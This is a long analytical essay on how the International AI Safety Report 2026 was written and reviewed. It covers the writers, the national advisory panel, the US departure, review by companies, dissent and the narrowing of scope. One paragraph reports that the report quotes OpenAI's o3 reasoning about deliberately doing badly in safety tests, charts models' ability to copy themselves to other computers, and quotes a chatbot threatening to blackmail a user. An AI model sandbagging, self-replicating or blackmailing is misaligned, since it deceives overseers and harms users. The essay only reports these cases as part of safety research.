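People who choose to work on the dangers of AI usually already believe that the dangers are serious, so a larger share of them could tilt the report towards alarm. But these organisations produce much of the evidence on emerging risks, and the report would be worse informed without them. Some writers therefore review research by their own colleagues. Epoch AI, for example, supplied the data for the First Key Update's chart of how well AI systems solve programming problems, and its researcher Anson Ho has written for both full editions.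 Scientific reviews often have this problem, and naming the writers of each section would help readers allow for it.

No writer or Senior Adviser lists an AI developer as an employer. Bengio seems to have treated this as a rule, or close to one. When Pascale Fung took a job at Meta, the Interim Report and the first edition noted that she had advised on them before she joined the company.

### The sceptics

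Kapoor is probably the only one of the 33 writers publicly known as a sceptic about extreme risks from AI. Narayanan and Acemoglu are the most prominent sceptics among the advisers. Three people out of 57 is not many, but dividing the group into sceptics and believers misses some of its variety. Nelson, for example, has focused on civil rights and the accountability of those who deploy AI.

Kapoor led the first edition's section on open models, which anyone can download and modify. In it, he argued for assessing how much danger a model adds beyond what existing technology already allows. His example was a 2023 MIT class that used a language model to work out how to make a biological weapon. He pointed out that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. According to Ali, Kapoor complained in early 2025 that discussion of AI safety had shifted from evidence towards speculation about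 existential risk.

The 2026 edition includes this idea of "marginal risk" in its glossary and gives open models their own section in the chapter on risk management. Outsiders can't tell how much of this is Kapoor's work, but his approach to the problem remained after the lead writers changed. He told Ali that the first edition was valuable because it showed agreement among people with "wildly different opinions", and that even setting out their disagreements was useful.

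The writers from AI safety organisations did not get everything they might have wanted either. Two of the newcomers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, have written about how a small group could use AI to seize power, but the edition they worked on has no separate section on that danger.

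## The Expert Advisory Panel and the absence of the United States

Apart from the UK's choice of Chair, governments had no formal say in who wrote the 2026 edition. They take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each nominates one person to read and comment on drafts. The panel is far more international than the writing team, and it is the main reason people describe the report as "backed" by some thirty countries. The United States, its most important member, had an official on the panel for the first edition and another on the list in July 2025, but has nobody on the panel in the February 2026 edition.

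### What members do

The UK government's rules of February 2024 let each government nominate whomever it likes. Their key sentence is badly worded and, read literally, gives every nation 31 representatives, but each has only ever had one. The rules set no qualifications or term of office, and they give Bengio no right to refuse a nominee. They call for a review of the membership after each AI summit.

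Bengio chairs the panel's meetings, where members give feedback on drafts. The panel should meet at least twice for each report. There seem to be no public minutes, so outsiders cannot tell who attended or what they asked for. With more than thirty members, a two-hour meeting would give each of them less than four minutes to speak, so much of the useful criticism probably arrives in writing.

The panel can only advise. Its members see a near-final version of the report and can ask for a note of any remaining disagreement, but they do not vote on the report or approve it. Government delegations, by contrast, approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line.

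The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy. The list of contributors in the first edition has no such sentence, but the First Key Update of October 2025 and the Second Key Update both do. The addition may have been meant to reassure governments that did not want to appear to support AI regulation. By then the US government was the most outspoken of these.

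The "technical feedback only" role is also smaller than the one Bengio promised at the start. When the UK government announced the first members in February 2024, he said of the report that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but the rules published the same day gave them a role in reviewing it instead.

Members have one duty that is not in those rules. According to the UK government's July 2025 list of Bengio's panel, they "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries. This makes sense for a report meant to reach policymakers, and some governments do publicise it. The Australian industry department, for example, has a web page on each of the two full editions. But promoting findings is hard to separate from agreeing with them, and the duty would be awkward for an official whose government disliked them.

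### Counting the countries

The number of countries on the panel has changed twice, and the number of organisations has changed too.

| | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park statement, November 2023 | 29 | EU | 30 |
| First panel, February 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| First edition, January 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | 33 |
| Panel list, July 2025 | 30 (two without a member) | EU, OECD, UN | 33 seats, 31 filled |
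| 2026 edition | 29 | EU, OECD, UN | 32 |

The founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), does not list New Zealand, which became the thirtieth country on the panel. The rules reserved seats for nations "present" at the summit, but in its press release the government wrote "invited". New Zealand was presumably invited but did not attend. According to a note the UK government added to the Bletchley Declaration, New Zealand joined it only on 23 October 2024, so the country seems to have sat on the panel for almost nine months before that.

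The 2026 edition is therefore back to 29 countries, now including New Zealand but not the United States.

The claim that more than 30 countries are involved goes back at least to May 2024, when a UK government press release described the Interim Report as "supported by over 30 nations", as well as the EU and the UN. The same press release also mentioned a panel from 30 nations. Readers of the 2026 edition can easily miss that the United States has left, because the list of contributors puts countries and organisations in a single alphabetical order, introduces them with "including", and does not mention any departures.

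The guest list of a 2023 summit still determines who can take part. The rules have no procedure for admitting another country, and more than 160 of the UN's 193 member states have no seat. Six of the 29 countries on the panel belong to the EU, which also has its own nominee. Africa has three seats (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), and so does Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico).

### The members

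Twenty-five of the 32 members in 2026 had also served on the first edition. Eight seats changed:

| Seat | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | vacant | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | probably Jonathan Collas |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | probably Aoife McLysaght |
| Kenya | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
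| OECD | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
| Philippines | Dominic Vincent Ligot | vacant | probably Leandro Angelo Aguirre |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
| United States | Saif Khan | Abby Warren | none |

The Australian government's page on Bengio's 2026 edition confirms Zhu's seat. Bengio's repository entry for the edition lists the other three newcomers as authors but doesn't give their countries. They must hold the seats of France, Ireland and the Philippines, because no other seats were open, and their names suggest which country each represents.

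The author list does not give jobs for these three. Of the other 29 members, 16 work for a government, a public agency or an international organisation. They include Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser; Denise Wong, of Singapore's media and technology regulator; and Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy on technology. Not all of the 16 are scientists. Andrea Monti is a legal expert for an Italian under-secretary of state, and Ahmet Halit Hatip handles EU and foreign relations at Türkiye's industry ministry.

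Eight of the nominees are academics or work at research institutes. China's nominee is Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who led the team behind a set of AI principles published in Beijing in 2019. India's is Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. South Korea's is Kyoung Mu Lee, an engineer at Seoul National University. The July 2025 list gives Lee the same job as Nigeria's nominee, which is evidently a copying mistake.

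Two panel members work for companies. Hiroaki Kitano, Japan's nominee, is chief technology officer of Sony Group, and José Ramón López Portillo of Mexico is managing director of LobsterTel. Three more are hard to classify. Hammam Riza runs an Indonesian body that brings together researchers and industry, Crystal Rugege heads a technology policy centre in Rwanda, and Oleksii Molchanovskyi chairs an expert committee on AI in Ukraine.

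Bengio seems to have kept employees of AI developers out of the writing team and the Senior Advisers, but he cannot keep them off the panel because he does not choose its members. Kitano, a senior Sony executive, reads the drafts on behalf of Japan. Companies that comment on drafts appear in a separate list of industry reviewers, which does not include Sony.

### Whom a nominee speaks for

The official documents use "representatives" and "nominees" interchangeably for the panel's members, although a representative speaks for a government and a nominee might be an independent expert whom the government picked. The rules do not specify which of these a member is, and they neither require members to consult their governments nor forbid it.

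For the officials, the distinction probably makes little practical difference. Chris Johnson, the British member, is chief scientific adviser at the department that commissioned the report and published the rules. Even if his doubts about a passage on biological weapons were personal, Bengio could hardly treat his comments as those of a private person.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's first nominee and deputy head of the funding agency Research Ireland, has given the most detailed public account of the role. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he described himself as a conduit between the report and the country's AI experts, and named three professors whose views he had passed on. The Irish experts had wanted the first edition to cover the effects of AI on human rights, and their objection reached Bengio through Seoighe as Ireland's. Seoighe said that Ireland "had flagged objections"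 to earlier drafts on this point and that the team in the UK had dealt with them in later versions.

This seems a good way to use the seat, because it brought in more expertise than one person has and the comments were about substance. But the public cannot tell how many countries work like this. A comment from India could be the view of the Indian government, of several Indian researchers, or of Ravindran alone. A country's silence is even harder to interpret. A government whose nominee did not comment on the chapter on risks has not necessarily accepted it, and may not have read it.

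The American members were both officials, so their comments were more likely than most to reflect the views of their government.

### What the United States declined to sign

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the first edition. The writers finished that edition in December 2024, under President Joe Biden, and it came out nine days after Donald Trump took office, so American support for it came largely from the Biden administration. By July 2025 the US member was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the same department who dealt with AI and technology. The new administration had apparently filled the seat, or at least had not given it up.

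It is unclear when the US left. Both of Bengio's Key Updates, the second from November 2025, still refer to 30 countries. This suggests that the US left in the last weeks before the report was published, but the evidence is weak because the July list also counted 30 countries when two of them had no member.

When the report was released, TIME's newsletter *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials and the Business of Pharma* (3 February 2026) reported that the Trump administration had "declined to sign off on" it. According to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026), a critical commentary on the decision, Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but had declined to sign the final one.

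Nobody signs the report, and the published rules do not provide for signatures, so it is odd to speak of declining to sign it. The word "sign" may not be Bengio's, because the sentence that the commentary puts in quotation marks was a reporter's paraphrase of him.

According to TIME's newsletter, the US declined to "sign off on" the report and was "not signing its name" to it, while thirty governments and organisations "cosigned" it. These phrases mean different things. Signing off would mean approving the text, which the rules do not require anyone to do. "Not signing its name" is probably the most accurate, because the nearest thing to a signature in the published edition is the list of contributors, which names every government with a member on the panel. The secretariat presumably checked with governments before printing their names, and the US presumably said no.

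The US may instead have withdrawn Warren after commenting, without waiting for the final draft. An unpublished request for approval is also possible, but it would contradict the official account of the panel. Either of the first two explanations would account for the US being missing from the list, but they have different implications for American opinion of the report. If the US refused to be listed beside the finished text, it had probably looked at it, but it could have withdrawn its nominee without reading the final version.

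The US may have declined only to be listed. The other 29 governments did not cosign anything. Their "backing" means only that they each nominated someone, let that person comment, and allowed their country's name to appear. PR Newswire's more careful wording, that the report "is backed by an Expert Advisory Panel", still suggests that the panel vouches for the findings. The disclaimer in the first edition says that the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported its development. The 2026 edition says that it does not "necessarily" represent them, which leaves room for a government to agree.

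A few governments have done more. The UK pays for the work, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. The US has not withdrawn from the 2023 agreement at Bletchley Park, which the 2026 edition cites as its mandate.

### Possible reasons

The US government has not explained its decision, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. But the government's views on international AI bodies are publicly known.

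In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the US did not sign the summit's closing statement. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan supported like-minded countries working together on AI, but said that too many such efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. In September, the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a UN debate that the US totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reported.

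After the report came out, the United States also opposed the UN's own scientific panel on AI. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) described the American objections as strong. Like Bengio's report, the panel is meant to assess evidence and has no power to regulate.

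Eight days later Kratsios spoke at the summit in New Delhi where the UK and India were presenting the report. He led a delegation that included an under secretary of commerce, from the department that had held the American seat, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In his speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he also argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

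Kratsios's objection to international forums that spread "a general atmosphere of fear" explains the decision better than his opposition to global governance does. The report sets no rules and recommends no policies, but it is mostly about what could go wrong with AI. The panel's duty to promote the findings at home would have added to the problem, because Warren, a lawyer in the Trump administration, would have had to publicise a report on AI risks a few weeks before Kratsios publicly urged people to stop worrying about them.

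The US may also have objected to particular passages, since it commented on drafts, but there is no public evidence of which ones. If a few passages were the only problem, the US could have asked Bengio to record its disagreement and stayed on the panel.

Equitablefutures sees the decision as one more withdrawal from international cooperation, after the US left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. This is plausible, but the administration was evidently still willing to sign an international text on AI that it found acceptable, even alongside China and the EU. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that the US joined about 90 other countries and organisations in signing the Delhi Declaration, the summit's closing statement.

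The simplest explanation is that no senior US official saw a benefit in putting the government's name on an international report about AI safety. This could be true even if the government objected to nothing in the report, and it would also explain the silence afterwards.

American policy has since become a little less dismissive of the risks themselves. In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a multi-agency task force to test the most advanced models before their release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily hand over unreleased models for security checks. The same week, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing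 whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In July, the US sent a White House adviser to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, where Bengio was presenting the UN panel's first report. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes this as participation "at the working level".

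None of this means the US has rejoined Bengio's panel, but Helberg's list overlaps with the 2026 edition, which has sections on cyberattacks and on AI-generated content used for crime. The disagreement is partly about who should assess these dangers and whether the US should do so in a forum it does not control.

### How much the absence matters

A reporter called the decision "largely symbolic", a phrase that equitablefutures misattributes to Bengio. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". TIME's newsletter argued that the report's mission, to give governments a shared understanding of the risks, is now in doubt because the country leading the AI race has stayed out.

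The absence of the United States was "largely symbolic" as far as the text of the report is concerned. Bengio had almost the same American support as a year earlier, but he did not have permission to print the country's name. The US government did not pay for the work or write any of it, though it commented on earlier versions. Eleven of the 33 writers work for American universities and organisations, as do at least nine of the 24 Senior Advisers. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft commented on drafts of both editions, and OpenAI is listed as a reviewer of only the second.

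The absence of the United States is arguably a real loss because most of the leading AI developers are American. The US government is better placed than any other to use the report to change how companies test their models or protect them from theft. An official who wants to use the findings in Washington also can no longer point out that the United States took part in the review.

This is a real drawback, but it is easy to exaggerate. The first edition had an American official on its panel, and within weeks of its publication Vance was in Paris dismissing worries about AI safety. A seat on the panel did not commit the US government to anything, and the new administration does not seem to have felt bound by it.

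The loss of information may matter more in the long run. Government staff who test models before release learn things about them that most academics cannot. They could not share secrets with a panel that includes China, but they could tell the writers that a claim was out of date or that a danger looked smaller in testing than in the published research. The 2026 edition probably lost only part of this feedback, because the US commented on earlier drafts, but a third edition would lose all of it if the US stayed away from the start.

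No other government left the panel after the United States did. Australia and the Philippines, which had no member in July 2025, both had one by February 2026. Of the two leading AI powers, only China is now on the panel. Its nominee, Yi Zeng, has no more power over the text than Rwanda's nominee, but American officials who already complain about Chinese influence in international bodies may see China's presence without the United States as another reason to stay away.

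## How drafts are reviewed and disagreements settled

Governments, companies and civil society groups can influence the text of the 2026 edition only by commenting on drafts. The writers consider these comments but do not have to accept them. The public cannot see what changes anyone requested. If the panel still disagrees at the end, Bengio decides.

### From first draft to print

The labour market section, in the chapter on risks, is a useful example because economists disagree about its subject. Specialists in the writing group presumably wrote the first version. Bengio and colleagues say that outside experts then read it, but they do not say which experts read which section. This section's readers were probably among the 71 informal reviewers, who include David Autor and Anton Korinek, two economists known for their work on automation. If each informal reviewer read one section, the report's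 16 sections would have had an average of four or five expert readers each.

The team then combines the sections into a consolidated draft and sends it to the panel, the Senior Advisers, and a group of companies and civil society organisations. Potential readers of the labour section at this stage included Acemoglu, who expects modest economic gains from AI, and OpenAI, whose products might replace some of the workers the section discusses. By then each section's argument is probably hard to change, so the early readers may have more influence than one would expect from an "informal" review.

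The panel has sometimes contributed before the review stage. In his foreword to the Interim Report, Bengio thanked the panel's members for helping to shape the report's scope before they commented on the full draft.

After reviewers comment, the writers, their leads and the Chair consider the comments and make changes "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues do not explain what makes a change appropriate. In a scientific journal, authors usually have to answer each reviewer in writing, and an editor who did not write the paper judges their answers. Bengio both leads the report's writers and has the final say that a journal editor would have. The panel then sees a near-final version, if the team still follows the rules of February 2024. A copyeditor and a citation specialist also help prepare the text for publication.

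A Chair can also add material after the review. Writing on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report, partly in the first person, and told readers to keep the new results in mind when reading all its risk assessments. The note also mentions a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, so he finished it no more than a few weeks before publication. There is no public record of who checked it. The note was useful, and without it the report would have been out of date when published, but it bypassed at least part of the normal process.

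Bengio and the secretariat do not seem to have published reviewers' comments, or their own responses, for any edition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took a more open approach. Its working group put a draft online in March 2025 with a feedback form and received over 60 submissions. In the final version, the group summarised the criticisms without naming the critics and explained what it had changed. The International AI Safety Report could do the same without embarrassing any government or company.

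The Interim Report is the closest the International AI Safety Report has come to a public draft. After it came out, Bengio invited companies and civil society groups to email evidence for the full report. The 2026 edition had no interim version.

### The outside reviewers

Far more organisations and people commented on the 2026 edition than on earlier ones.

| Outside reviewers | Interim Report (2024) | First edition (2025) | 2026 edition |
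|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society organisations | 4 | 19 | 30 |
| Individuals | 3 | 6 | 71 |

The four organisations that commented on the Interim Report were all British, and the UK's AI Safety Institute commented too. The individuals in the first two columns are people Bengio thanked by name for their help, and some may not have reviewed drafts, so the jump to 71 may be partly due to fuller acknowledgements.

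Eleven of the 14 companies returned for the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The seven new companies were OpenAI, HumAIn, South Korea's LG AI Research and Naver, Italy's Domyn, Rwanda's Digital Umuganda and Kenya's Qhala. Not all of the companies build AI models. Deloitte, for example, is a consultancy.

The three that left are the Chinese developer Zhipu, the South African developer Lelapa AI and the picture agency Shutterstock. Shutterstock's main interest was presumably copyright, which the new edition does not cover. Zhipu's departure matters more, because it was the only Chinese company on the first list and no Chinese developer replaced it. Five of the twelve current language models that Bengio and colleagues give as examples are Chinese, including Zhipu's GLM-4.5. Unlike American developers, Chinese developers apparently could not correct mistakes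 about their models before publication. There is no public explanation. Zhipu may have declined, and the secretariat may have asked others without success. Some large Western developers, such as Amazon, Mistral and xAI, are not on either list.

Eighteen of the 19 civil society organisations also returned, and 12 new ones joined, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences. "Civil society" is a loose label here, since one of the newcomers, NASSCOM, is the Indian technology industry's trade association.

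Five of the 30 organisations also employ someone on the writing team: the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI, SaferAI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. SaferAI's Malcolm Murray was one of the three chapter leads. These five organisations are not fully independent of the text they reviewed, though colleagues often make good critics because they know the subject and can be blunt.

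### Companies commenting on their own products

AI companies have an interest in how the report describes their models and safeguards. At first, the team intentionally excluded the private sector "to avoid conflicts of interest", as Bengio wrote in the Chair's note near the end of the Interim Report.

In the same note, he said he would let companies contribute to the next report. He argued that they had driven most of the recent progress in AI and had done some of the research on managing its risks that the Interim Report cited. The UK government added in its press release that evidence from industry and others would help the report keep pace with the technology.

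Bengio had asked only for "submissions of evidence", but by January 2025 companies were reviewing the text itself. This gave them a larger role, because a company that reads a draft can object to what the writers have said about it, as well as give them evidence.

The best argument for including companies among the reviewers is that they know things nobody else does. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that there is too little public information about how developers build, test and protect their most advanced models, especially those used only internally. A reviewer at Anthropic can spot a mistake about Claude that an academic would miss. But the writers often cannot check what such a reviewer tells them. If a company objects to a worrying passage and cites its own unpublished tests, the writers must either trust the company or ignore what may be the best evidence available.

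The usual reply to the objection is that companies have no veto, because the writers can reject any comment. Seoighe made a similar point about the first edition, telling Silicon Republic that industry and government groups had given feedback but that the aim was to look at the risks "from a purely scientific perspective". The writers' right to reject comments does prevent a company from blocking a finding, but a company could still persuade them to soften one.

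The 2026 edition gives little sign that this happened, since much of it is unflattering to the companies that reviewed it. Bengio and colleagues print extracts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 during safety tests that mention the possibility of deliberately doing badly. They also chart how well models from OpenAI and Anthropic perform the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers. But they quote a chatbot's threat to blackmail a user without naming the chatbot or its maker. That was probably a choice of style, but without the reviewers' comments, nobody outside the project can rule out that a reviewer asked for the names to be left out.

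### The rules for disputes

Under the UK government's rules, when panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails after the panel has met, the Chair decides on the substance. The panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A noted view does not change the text, so it is useful to a panel member mostly as a threat. Bengio wants the report to look like a shared assessment, and a footnote recording that Japan or Brazil rejects a finding would undermine that, so he has a reason to compromise beforehand. A noted view also lets governments stay on the panel without seeming to accept everything in the report.

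Only panel members have this right. A writer or Senior Adviser who loses an argument with Bengio has no guaranteed space to explain their disagreement, and neither does a company or a civil society group. They can only rely on the disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent their views, or complain elsewhere. This is a little odd, because the writers and advisers are more likely than a government official to have a serious scientific objection.

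These steps, like most of the rules, formally covered only the first report. They probably still applied afterwards, because in July 2025 the UK government's web page for the rules and Bengio's panel both still described the option to note dissenting views.

### The Irish dissent

The Interim Report is the only edition with a page of "Differing views". Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, was the only one of the panel's 32 members to use it, and has two entries.

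In the first, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". The Interim Report stated that the future of AI was not predetermined, but Seoighe thought its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

In the second, he asked for future versions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and to discuss regulation as well as technical solutions for reducing these risks. He also wanted them to explain how developers can assess a system's impact on human rights before they build and release it, and called the lack of such an explanation a significant omission.

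Seoighe objected to the tone and scope, which are matters of judgement that more evidence would not have settled. Neither entry disputes a scientific finding.

Bengio did not reply to Seoighe in print. His Chair's note, two pages earlier, has its own list of improvements for the next report, but the list does not include human rights. He hoped the next report would draw on more research, be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were, and say more about the environment and the global "AI divide".

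The dissent seems to have worked anyway, since Seoighe says later versions addressed the point about human rights. Bengio may also have been responding to Seoighe's complaint about tone when he added a statement to the opening pages of the first edition that AI helps people and organisations be more effective "most of the time, in most applications".

Ireland's success on human rights did not last. The International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions human rights among the broader concerns it leaves mainly to other assessments. Ireland had a new nominee by then, and there is no public record of whether the country objected again.

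Neither full edition has a page of differing views. The rules also allow dissent in footnotes. Neither edition's introductory pages mention any such footnotes, but they would be easy to miss in such long documents.

There are several possible reasons. The writers had only six months to produce the Interim Report, and more time on the later editions may have allowed them to settle objections before they finished. Some governments may also prefer to complain in private. The United States, which had the most obvious reason to record a dissent in 2026, left the panel's list instead. Perhaps nobody offered members the option of recording a dissent for the later editions, since only the Interim Report states that they had it.

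### How the text words disagreement

The rules cover disagreement among experts in general separately from disagreement on the panel. The report must state clearly where experts agree and explain "where and why" they disagree.

The labour section of the 2026 edition presents disagreement well. Bengio and colleagues begin by stating that "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts." Some economists, they write, predict modest economic effects and little change in total employment, while others argue that wages and employment will fall significantly if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. They trace much of the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people can and whether new kinds of work will appear.

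This is more helpful than a compromise forecast because readers can see what they would have to believe to take either side, and that the evidence so far does not settle the matter. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but others found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

This wording is weak because "some" and "others" could mean almost any split, so a reader cannot tell whether economists are evenly divided or whether nine out of ten expect modest effects. Claims of agreement have the same problem. One table in the 2026 edition lists what "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do, but it cites no survey. The writers may well be right about what most experts think, but readers have to trust them.

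The contributors have also changed how they describe their own disagreements. In the Interim Report and the first edition, they wrote in the first person that "we continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Computer Weekly headlined its article on the Interim Report *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Seoighe told Silicon Republic that much of the disagreement over the first edition was about how soon dangers such as losing control of AI might arrive. According to that edition's conclusion, some experts think such risks are decades away, while others expect severe dangers within a few years.

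The conclusion of the 2026 edition puts more weight on agreement. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors differ on how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. But they claim "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings that AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that methods for managing risks are getting better but remain insufficient. The claim is believable, partly because the findings are so broad that someone who thinks AI is a normal technology and someone who fears human extinction could both accept all three.

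### What counts as evidence

The UK government's rules allow the writers to use sources that have not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too quickly to rely on peer-reviewed research alone. The report must still cite "only high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limits of the evidence where relevant.

This rule is sensible for the subject because peer review often takes many months, and the 2026 edition covers evidence from up to two months before its publication. Many of its more than 1,400 references are preprints (papers posted online before peer review) or documents that AI companies publish about their own models.

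The rules do not define "high-quality" or make anyone responsible for checking it, so the writers have to judge each source and reviewers have to catch their mistakes. Sometimes the text gives readers enough detail to judge for themselves. In the section on human autonomy, for example, Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people that linked heavy use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. They mention that the participants assessed themselves and that research on the question is at an early stage.

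The reference lists and in-text citations also mark industry sources with an asterisk. In the 2026 edition, the asterisk means that a for-profit AI company published the paper or that more than half of the authors are affiliated with one. The first edition considered authors' affiliations only for preprints, and half of the authors was enough. Bengio warned in that edition that the marks relied on the affiliations printed in each paper and might be incomplete.

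The asterisk is useful because some findings depend entirely on companies. The 2026 edition estimates that about 490,000 vulnerable people use ChatGPT each week. The figure is the share of users who show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis, multiplied by the total number of users. Both numbers have asterisks, and the share comes from OpenAI. The estimate may still be the best available, since few outsiders could produce one, but readers should know that OpenAI supplied data on the harms of its own product and also commented on the draft.

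Some industry research has no asterisk, however. Two papers lack one despite meeting the 2026 definition. One is the AlphaFold 3 paper, most of whose authors worked for Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs. The other is "Attention Is All You Need", in which Google researchers introduced the design behind most current AI models. The team seems to have kept applying the old rule, which exempted papers in journals and conference proceedings. One Google paper on image recognition has no asterisk in the first edition, which cites the conference version, but has one in the 2026 edition, which cites the preprint. The asterisks therefore understate how much of the evidence comes from industry. They also do not cover research that companies funded but did not carry out.

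### Declarations of interest

The rules require the report to be transparent about its contributors' interests as well as its sources. Many scientific journals do this by printing a statement in which authors disclose consulting work, shares and research funding that might bias them. The 2026 edition has no such statement. The secretariat may have collected declarations privately, but readers would not be able to see them.

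The report lists the employers of its writers and Senior Advisers, which reveals the most obvious conflicts of interest but not whether a professor advises an AI company or holds its shares. It lists the informal reviewers without affiliations. They include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, so companies had more ways to take part in the review than the list of 18 suggests.

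Bengio's own interests as Chair show why declarations would help. The section on loss of control describes "potentially promising" research on AI that makes predictions without acting as an agent. This closely matches the "Scientist AI" project at LawZero, an organisation that Bengio leads and that raises money for this kind of research. The section does not mention the connection. The passage is short, and other approaches get more space. LawZero also appears beside Bengio's name in the list of contributors, but a policymaker who reads only the section on loss of control would not see it.

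## What changed from the first edition in scope, method and timing

The 2026 edition covers fewer risks than the first and adds forecasts and scenarios for 2030. The timing also changed, with two short Key Updates published between the editions. The forecasts and updates are modest improvements. The narrower scope is harder to judge, because the reasons Bengio gives for it explain only some of the choices.

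### What left the report and what came in

The first edition had thirteen sections on specific risks. The 2026 edition kept seven of these subjects, dropped six and added one, human autonomy. The page counts below come from the two tables of contents.

| Risk | Pages in first edition | Pages in 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content used for crime and other harm | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
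| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Reliability | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | none | 7 |
| Environment | 11 | none |
| Bias | 8 | none |
| Market concentration | 5 | none |
| Privacy | 5 | none |
| Copyright | 5 | none |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 | none |

The first edition's longest section on any risk was about the environment. The six dropped sections took up 38 of the 96 pages in the chapter on risks. The seven subjects that stayed went from 49 pages to 44, although a page may not hold the same amount of text in both editions. By this rough measure, the narrower scope did not make the report deeper. It did shift the emphasis toward loss of control, which rose from about 10 percent of the chapter to about 15 percent even though its section became two pages shorter.

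Bengio and colleagues name four of the six dropped subjects in a footnote, but omit market concentration and the global research divide. The Indian minister's foreword lists "concentration of power" among the impacts the edition reviews, though no section covers it.

Some of the missing material appears in the chapter on capabilities, where it is used to assess what could limit AI progress. Bengio and colleagues cite a projection that AI computing worldwide would need about as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026, and they conclude that power shortages will probably not stop developers from training larger models before 2030. They no longer discuss how this energy use affects the climate. They also cite an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips, but they use it to help explain why chip shortages need not hold back the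 biggest companies, rather than to warn about market concentration.

The 2026 report treats bias as a matter of uneven performance. In one study the chapter describes, AI models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday American culture but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopian culture. Other research found that models may fail to suggest restaurants in poorer areas. No section assesses the harm this unevenness causes or what to do about it.

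The new section on human autonomy is about people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It covers "automation bias", the tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny, and companion apps, which have tens of millions of users. A small share of these users show signs of becoming lonelier and having less contact with other people.

In the first edition, the title of the chapter on managing risks limited it to "technical approaches". The 2026 version drops the word "technical" from the title and broadens the chapter with eight closing pages on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover when safeguards fail. Examples include protecting critical infrastructure, building tools that detect AI-generated content, and preparing institutions for new threats. The chapter also gained the section on open models, previously in the chapter on risks, and lost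 six pages on technical methods for privacy.

### Why the scope narrowed

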